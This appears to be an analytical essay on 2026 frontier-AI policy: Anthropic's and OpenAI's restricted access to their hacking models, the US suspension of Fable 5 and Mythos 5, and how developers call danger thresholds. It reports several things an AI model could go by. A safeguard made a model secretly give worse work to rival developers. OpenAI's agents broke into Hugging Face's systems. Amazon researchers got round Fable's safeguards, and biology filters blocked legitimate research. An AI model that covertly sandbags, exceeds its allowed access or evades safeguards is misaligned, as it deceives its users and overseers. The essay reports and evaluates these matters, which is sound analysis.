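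The biology filters may be a clearer example of a continuing disadvantage for Anthropic. They blocked a lot of legitimate research, and 新智元 reports that competitors advertised their own lighter restrictions to frustrated customers. After an update in August, Fable handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests, which suggests that the filters had been blocking many requests unnecessarily.

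### What Anthropic told investors

Five days after Constantin reported Amodei's reply, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The filing has to list the risks to the business, partly because investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning might impress customers in a product announcement, but in an S-1 it also protects the company from shareholder lawsuits.

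Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the company described its caution differently to different audiences, in terms that suited each. Amodei had told a critic that caution was expensive, while the prospectus presented it to investors as closer to ordinary business. The contrast is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic sees talk of danger as its best way to raise money, although lawyers influence the tone of any prospectus.

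The filing does discuss a drawback of the safeguards that let Anthropic release a Mythos-class model. With Fable, the company began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even though it had promised some business customers that it would keep none. It said it needed the data to catch people trying to get around the safeguards. A hospital or law firm that cannot let a supplier store its files may have to use another model. Mowshowitz lists this data-retention problem among the reasons for the weak third quarter, but he does not estimate how much business Anthropic lost because of it.

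Shareholders who dislike such costs will have little power to prevent them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements would let Anthropic withhold a profitable model against its investors' wishes, but would also let it release a dangerous one.

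### Sincere beliefs that suit the business

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, explains how safety policies that Anthropic sincerely believes in can also serve its business. In his account, frontier models cost billions of dollars to build and competitors soon imitate them with cheaper ones, so a developer that sells only access to a model may never recover its costs. It does better if customers do their daily work in its own products, because they then find it harder to leave and their work produces data that could improve the next model.

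Thompson argues that Anthropic's safety measures push it in this direction. Keeping customers' data for 30 days helps the company detect misuse but also leaves it holding valuable data. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but Thompson suspects that it eventually will, perhaps in the name of safety, unless the policy drives away many customers. He also expects Anthropic to restrict its API on safety grounds while offering more of its models' abilities through its own products.

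His most striking example is a safeguard that Anthropic announced with Fable. The model would do worse work, without notice, for anyone using it to develop a rival frontier model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up other developers who might take fewer precautions. It later changed the policy so that Fable openly passes such requests to an older model. The original safeguard came closer to foreclosure than Glasswing did, because it deliberately gave worse service to people building competitors to Claude.

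Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere about these reasons. In his account, they believe only they take the dangers of superintelligence seriously enough, so they see measures that strengthen the company as protecting everyone. He compares them with Apple, which has long presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right. He finds the same habit more worrying in a company trying to build superintelligence, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal.

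Thompson's view is hard to disprove, since almost any policy of a successful company can look profitable in hindsight. But if safety and profit coincide as neatly as he suggests, Anthropic should seldom do anything for safety that clearly hurts its business. The biology filters and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies are hard to reconcile with his view, as is the data policy if it contributed to the slow third quarter.

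Anthropic's latest pause may be a more demanding test. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). When it withheld a model in April, its sales were growing by nearly half every month. The new pause comes after a quarter in which it struggled against OpenAI, and while it is trying to sell shares.

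## OpenAI's vetted access to cyber models

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, though he conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, accused Anthropic in a staff memo of trading on "fear, restriction" and a belief that only a few elite people should be in charge of AI. That month, OpenAI announced a model for security work that it too would give only to vetted customers.

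### How the programme works

OpenAI began vetting security users on 5 February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer or an attacker. Safeguards meant to stop attackers also obstructed programmers. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, people who proved their identity would meet fewer refusals, and those who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders.

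On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These were targets, and the announcement did not give the number of people who had applied or been turned away. OpenAI reserved its specialised models for a smaller group:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
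|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 22 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | "Trusted defenders", still in limited release |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Members of the programme's upper tier |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected organisations in the upper tier |

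The programme is now part of Daybreak, a range of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red relaxes them on more models and adds access to the specialised ones.

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. A company called Persona checks the applicant's identity using a government ID and signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI also requires a physical security key for signing in, and warns that passing every step does not guarantee approval. Organisations fill in a form, and Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then judges for itself whether the applicant is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

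OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what vetted users could access in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack on a publicly known flaw and offered a harmless scanner instead. The version for vetted users wrote the attack but would not aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and aimed it at a live website. OpenAI said it would keep blocking credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

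By August OpenAI had moved that boundary. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advertised GPT-5.6-Cyber using an example request that the older GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused. The request was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts browser cookies. It comes close to credential theft, because stolen cookies can let an attacker into someone's accounts.

The August announcement also reported how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber with 57.3%. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. These figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure compliance more than skill. They suggest that the tier open to individuals provides very little of what OpenAI considers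 most dangerous.

### Chosen partners and open applications

Glasswing was the more exclusive programme when it began. Anthropic picked about 50 organisations and published the names of its launch partners, whereas OpenAI invited anyone who could pass its checks. Membership carries little prestige in a programme with thousands of members. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

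However, OpenAI reserved its best tools for an upper tier that required a further application. Willison (2026) noticed this on the day of the April announcement and said it did not feel "particularly different" from Glasswing. OpenAI had promised "clear, objective criteria", but the factors it now lists include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A large security company can demonstrate that more easily than a freelance researcher, and Anthropic could have used the same criterion to choose its partners.

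The programme also gives some members a commercial advantage over others. Ordinary members may use Daybreak only for their own internal security work, while approved partners may also build it into what they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names sixteen partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and explains that their access does not pass to their customers. A company that wants a partner's AI-assisted service therefore has to keep paying the partner. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Glasswing, so neither developer could offer them something the other withheld entirely.

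Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ability to do accounts or write essays. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only who could use it with its refusals removed. If the refusals reliably block dangerous requests, OpenAI's approach fits the danger much better, because customers can still use the model for harmless work such as spreadsheets.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, sometimes overcame these refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI has other protections, including automated monitors, so not all of the remaining requests would have succeeded. But an attacker can try many times, and one who gets past every protection does not need to pass an identity check.

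Identity checks establish who applicants are but not what they intend. If 10,000 people apply, 100 of them mean harm, and the checks stop 90 of those, ten attackers still get in. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, acknowledges that the measures will not prevent all misuse. A short list of well-known companies would probably contain fewer attackers, though each company has many employees. The April breach also showed that outsiders could get into Mythos Preview without being on any list. Open application does more for small software maintainers whom an AI developer would never think to invite.

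Neither design deals with a model that misbehaves without a malicious user. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved. Because OpenAI was itself the user, vetting customers could not have helped.

OpenAI tightened access as its models improved. In August it offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations, but by late November individuals could no longer apply. On 1 September it planned to let Blue members use Astra for advanced security work soon after launch. Three months later they could do so only inside an organisation that had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. Anthropic had started from different principles, but it loosened access and began taking applications in October, which left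 the two companies with much the same arrangement.

### Does the restriction contradict Altman?

Altman's phrase was about how Anthropic promoted its model. A company can restrict access to a dangerous tool and object when a rival makes a spectacle of doing so without contradicting itself, particularly if its chief executive accepts that some of the danger is real. In its fairly restrained April announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI did not call the model too dangerous to release, and it said the safeguards then in use were good enough for broad deployment of its current models.

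Dresser's memo is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI did, because it attacked restriction itself. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the company's leaders to "stop caricaturing Anthropic" and said that such talk encouraged tribalism when the companies needed to cooperate on safety. The memo was also marketing. Dresser told staff that OpenAI's "positive message" would win, and a company that sells openness against a rival's caution benefits commercially from making that caution look sinister.

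OpenAI's tone changed over the summer. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest rating on its own scale, in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI told a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency as the reason for the announcement. On 10 August OpenAI warned that attackers would use AI at "unprecedented speed and scale" and that defenders were running out of time, then invited defenders to apply for Daybreak. If "fear-based marketing" means frightening people about a threat and selling them protection from it, the term fits this warning and invitation at least as well as it fits Glasswing.

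As with Mythos, the warning may have been accurate. OpenAI also reported drawbacks that a pure advertisement would leave out. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back certain large training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI told customers Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Altman was also issuing warnings long before Anthropic existed. In 2015, according to Platformer, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

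The restriction does not contradict the criticism of Anthropic, but OpenAI's publicity weakens that criticism. Outsiders who distrust Anthropic's alarming announcements about unreleased models have the same reason to distrust OpenAI's.

### Imitation or a common danger?

The case for imitation rests mostly on timing and presentation. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specially trained variant of a model OpenAI already sold, appeared seven days after Mythos Preview, and Willison called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, previewed in May, mainly to refuse less than the ordinary GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. A company envious of the attention Mythos had received might well give such a variant its own name, restrict access to it, and announce that it was for defenders of critical infrastructure.

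A model that refuses fewer requests can be more dangerous without being more capable, because refusals keep attackers from using the abilities it already has. OpenAI had been vetting users for two months when Anthropic announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that in February OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level, and described its safeguards as a "precautionary approach" because it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. The identity checks, credits and invitation-only route all date from then, before Glasswing existed, so OpenAI cannot have copied them from it.

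Outside tests support the idea that similar abilities called for similar precautions. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites an early test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. In the institute's later figures, GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos.

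However, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release with safeguards while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities, from everyone outside its programme. This counts against both explanations in their simple forms. If the companies chose their precautions according to the danger, one of them misjudged it. If OpenAI was copying a successful launch, it left out the restricted access that had made that launch famous.

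OpenAI tightened its restrictions as its models grew more capable, as would be expected if danger drove them. It gave the narrowest access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model as a major leap in security research, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small number of initial customers to fears of misuse. In OpenAI's tests, the model built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it had reproduced, compared with 166 exploits by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). This pattern is only moderate evidence that danger drove the restrictions, because a company that wanted prestige would also restrict its best model most.

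Most likely, OpenAI began vetting because its models were becoming useful to attackers, and competition with Anthropic then influenced when it announced new tiers and how it packaged them. A rival's success can also make a sincere precaution easier to approve. After April, someone at OpenAI who wanted to restrict a model could point to Glasswing as evidence that customers would put up with it.

### When every developer vets its customers

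For an outsider trying to judge the two companies, OpenAI's reasons for restricting its models matter less than the fact that both companies now do it. Once careful and indifferent developers adopt the same practice, outsiders can no longer use it to tell them apart.

As it becomes more common for developers to vet the users of their hacking models, a developer reveals more by not doing so. Vetting has become like a restaurant's hygiene certificate, which attracts few customers but would lose the restaurant many if it were missing. Suppose an observer thinks that 30% of developers are careful, and that 99% of careful developers and 90% of indifferent ones vet their users. Learning that a developer vets its users raises the observer's estimate that it is careful only to about 32%, while learning that it doesn't lowers the estimate to about 4%.

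Vetting also costs a developer fewer sales when its rivals apply the same checks, because the customers it turns away have nowhere better to go. The checks still differ between developers. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an applicant complains of passing the identity check and still being refused, although another vetting scheme had approved them instantly. Only the refusal was stopping them from trying OpenAI's Codex in place of Anthropic's Claude Code. One complaint, possibly caused by a software fault, is weak evidence of how often this happens. But vetting is a costly signal only if it loses the developer sales like this one, which the developer could avoid by making its checks easier to pass.

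Outsiders can therefore learn more from how strictly a developer applies its checks than from whether it has them. OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. To test that, an observer would need to know how many large customers OpenAI has refused and how its refusal rate changes when a competitor loosens its rules. Neither company has to publish those figures, and a developer that admitted anyone who paid enough would have good reason to withhold them.

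## The US order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which customers could use their most dangerous models. On 12 June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic by barring foreign nationals from Fable 5, which had gone on general release three days earlier, and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers could not use Fable again until 1 July.

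### From the order to the return

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

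US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreigners in the US, including Anthropic's own staff, as well as to customers abroad. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A reporter's post collected by Backlist describes Amodei telling Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replying, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, Lutnick intended the general shutdown.

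Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown took part in the later talks, while Amodei kept his distance, which helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that there were "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in this group and notes that Anthropic had first released Mythos in much the same way.

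The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to important new models, as well as computing power to test them. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the bypass that had prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests.

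### What the government objected to

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military intelligence could use, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo and three other members of Congress asked him for the evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to reverse its decision.

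Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence, which Kessler said did not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

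The phone call was about research at Amazon. Anthropic confirmed that the government issued the order after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Gizmodo relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the research, but Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that he did. Amazon had a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success. Fortune (2026) notes that it had invested about $8 billion in the company and committed up to $25 billion more. The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would exploit the bypass.

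Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. The US export order therefore could not keep this ability from China, because a Chinese model already had it.

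Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they show only that this bypass unlocked nothing special. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an official could reasonably have worried about what a better bypass would unlock. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, despite thousands of hours of trying. It also said that someone probably would eventually.

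Anthropic's caution may have made the flaw look worse. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Suppose a developer blocks 100 kinds of request, of which only 20 are dangerous. A bypass that unblocks one kind at random will unblock a harmless kind four times out of five, but it will still count as a failure of the safeguards. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #173* that Anthropic could have "fixed" the bypass by no longer blocking the harmless requests.

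Officials and developers also had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

### Did Anthropic's warnings bring on the order?

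In the published accounts, neither Lutnick nor Kessler cites Anthropic's warnings as a reason for the order, but it is a plausible inference that the warnings contributed. A report that an AI model can find software bugs would probably not have reached the Treasury Secretary if nobody had thought the model dangerous. Axios noted that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anyone who had believed that judgment had reason to be alarmed by a flaw in the safeguards.

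But officials could judge the danger without Anthropic's publicity. The UK's AI Security Institute had published its own tests of Mythos Preview, and since April Anthropic had been working privately with several US agencies on the executive order about advanced AI that President Trump issued on 2 June. A developer that briefed the government honestly but never spoke to the press might have received the same letter.

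Amodei's reaction to the bypass may have mattered more than anything he had said in April. Mowshowitz writes that administration officials called him about it, and that because he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, they later complained that he did not take it seriously enough. Bove cites a Politico report that he resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He may have been right about the bypass, but officials who remembered the alarm over Mythos could easily have found his calm suspicious.

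Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted two days after the June order that "every passing day" proved his department was right to throw the company out. Nolan reports that a federal court found the government's earlier actions retaliatory in August, though an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

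Mowshowitz considers the order a naked demonstration of power. He reads posts by David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, as a sign that some people around the administration wanted to punish Anthropic for its warnings. Sacks had endorsed an essay arguing that companies that believe their own warnings about AI should stop building it. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute concerned with AI risk, thought Sacks was trying to call a bluff. Both interpretations are guesses about motive from social media, and Sacks did not sign the order.

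Hostility alone would not easily explain why the government restored the models within three weeks, once Anthropic had addressed the bypass. Semafor reports that the government also approved the short list of partners to whom OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The warnings probably helped make a minor bypass look like an emergency, and the feud may explain why officials gave Anthropic ninety minutes instead of a few days.

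### Lost sales, doubts and souvenirs

Anthropic has not published an estimate of what the suspension cost. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or roughly $127 million a day. If losing Fable reduced sales by a tenth from 13 to 30 June, the company lost about $230 million in revenue, or 2% of the quarter's total. The loss could be much smaller, because customers had used Fable for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8.

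Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss. Fable came back on 1 July, the first day of the quarter, so the suspension interrupted service almost entirely in the much stronger second quarter. It could have hurt later sales only through lasting doubts or the stricter classifier. New model pricing and contractual discounts also weakened the third quarter, reducing revenue by about $600 million from the second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

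Investors' reactions are also hard to measure. FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* describes a fall in the price of a contract that let people bet on the company's value before its shares were on sale. A 3.7% drop in Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion would be about $36 billion. But traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, so a few of them could have moved the price.

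FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled the effect on Anthropic's valuation before and after the government lifted the order. Its pessimistic forecast recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. In that model, the order mainly made the worst outcomes worse, and lifting it undid half to three-quarters of the damage.

The suspension, on a Friday evening, showed customers that they could suddenly lose a model they relied on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every internal tool that might call such a model and be ready to disable the model or switch to another. Customers abroad had more reason to worry because the order was aimed at them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)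 reports that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Fortune suggested that foreign customers might gradually move to models made in their own countries, but that Europe had no real alternative.

Anthropic listed the episode among the risks in its share prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" however they end, and that the government could take similar action again. The warning is not evidence that customers left.

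The order might also have made Fable look impressive. A government with no AI model to sell had treated Fable as a matter of national security, and Apple had boasted of similar treatment for the Power Mac G4. But Apple could still sell in its home market while it advertised the restriction, whereas Anthropic could not sell Fable to anyone. In addition, the reported reason for the order was a fault in the product.

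Mowshowitz mentions a website where people could write about what Fable had meant to them or buy merchandise. The site shows that some users were fond of Fable, but it is poor evidence of what companies will pay for a model.

Anthropic argued that cheaper models also had the abilities described in the Amazon report, an argument that a company trying to exploit the prestige is unlikely to have made. It still claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. That distinction also suited its business, because it needed people to think that Mythos 5 was dangerous and that Fable was safe to buy.

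### The price of being believed

Stratechery summed up the cynics' question for Anthropic: why fight a government that is "doing exactly what you claim to want"? Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In policy proposals published shortly before the order, it suggested that courts should enforce such restrictions except when a risk was imminent. A private letter with no stated evidence fell far short of these standards. But a company that cared only about sales would have made the same objection, so Anthropic's objection reveals little about its sincerity.

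The order is more informative about the price of danger claims. In the earlier numerical example, withholding a model cost a developer 100 in revenue and, at its highest, brought a reward of 110 in publicity and other benefits. A careful developer also valued the harm avoided at 60. Now suppose that publicising the danger creates a probability *q* that the government will later shut down one of the developer's products, at a cost of 200. The expected reward becomes

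$$B = 110 - 200q$$

| Developer's estimate of *q* | Expected reward | Who withholds the model and publicises the danger |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 106 | Careful and indifferent |
| 20% | 70 | Careful only |
| 40% | 30 | Neither |

A moderate risk of state action therefore makes the warning informative again, because it deters developers that only want publicity. A large risk also deters careful developers from giving the warning, although they could still withhold a model without saying why.

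The risk of a shutdown deters exaggeration less than the table may suggest, because the government can also act on a true warning. If an honest description carries an 18% chance of a shutdown and an exaggerated one 20%, exaggerating raises the expected loss by only 2% of 200, or 4. The risk deters the developer of a weak model even less, since a shutdown would lose it few sales. It matters most to a developer that hopes to sell a strong model widely, as Anthropic did.

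The relevant value of *q* is the one the developer assumed when it issued its warning. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, so Anthropic could hardly have predicted it in April. The company called the order a misunderstanding and had no system for checking users' nationality, which it might have built if it had expected such a rule. But the February ban and the Pentagon's designation had already shown that this government was willing to act against Anthropic. The company probably expected some risk of state action when it announced Mythos Preview, but much less than it later faced. The June losses therefore add only a little to the evidence that its April warning was sincere.

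Developers that have issued warnings since June knew more about the risk that the government would restrict their models. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned the committee that his bureau could restrict the models of developers that did not cooperate under the June executive order. That order lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, after Anthropic's experience had made the risk of restrictions visible. That gives outsiders somewhat more reason to believe the announcement, unless OpenAI had already reassured officials in private.

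The same risk gives developers a reason to keep quiet. Soares thought Sacks was in effect pressuring AI companies to stay silent about the danger, and hoped none would give in. Outsiders would struggle to notice if one did, because a developer hiding a danger looks much like one that hasn't found any.

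## How developers decide that a system has crossed a danger threshold

The company that built a model usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It also has a stake in the answer. A developer that benefits from seeming to hold something dangerous might decide too readily that its model is dangerous, and one that faces expensive obligations might decide too late. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after evaluating the risk itself.

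### Four threshold calls

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had designed for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, asked experts to probe it, given it long virology tasks and tested whether it could get past the screening of DNA orders. The results did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule that out.

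Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public with safeguards that included classifiers to block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. It rated the system High for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of this ability and was taking a precautionary approach. It took the same approach in 2026 to the hacking skills of GPT-5.3-Codex. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews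 the evidence for such ratings and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. OpenAI released the agent to paying customers with extra monitoring and blocks on dangerous biology.

In April 2026, Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the matching safeguards anyway. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In one trial, biologists with PhDs used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Experts who probed the model found it good at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. According to Anthropic, its specialists write up such findings and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The company then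 withheld the model because of its hacking skills, which no threshold covered.

In November 2026 Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model. Some teams worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

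Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments based on the company's own risk assessments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone could use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

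| System | Formal call | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the threshold for known weapons | Everyone, with ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High for biology, as a precaution | Paying customers, with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | CB-2 not crossed; no threshold for hacking | Selected organisations |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | CB-2 not crossed | Everyone for Fable 5.2; approved organisations for Mythos 5.2 |

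Developers' formal decisions about thresholds did not reliably match who could use each system. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, and both systems were sold to the public. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public even though it decided that the system had not crossed its higher thresholds.

### Why the RSP did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos

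According to a footnote in the Mythos system card, the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and automated research, but none for hacking, so it could hardly have required the decision. The 2024 version said that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, but version 3.4 still has no hacking threshold. Hacking skill matters under the policy only if it adds to one of the listed dangers, for instance by making a model better at sabotage.

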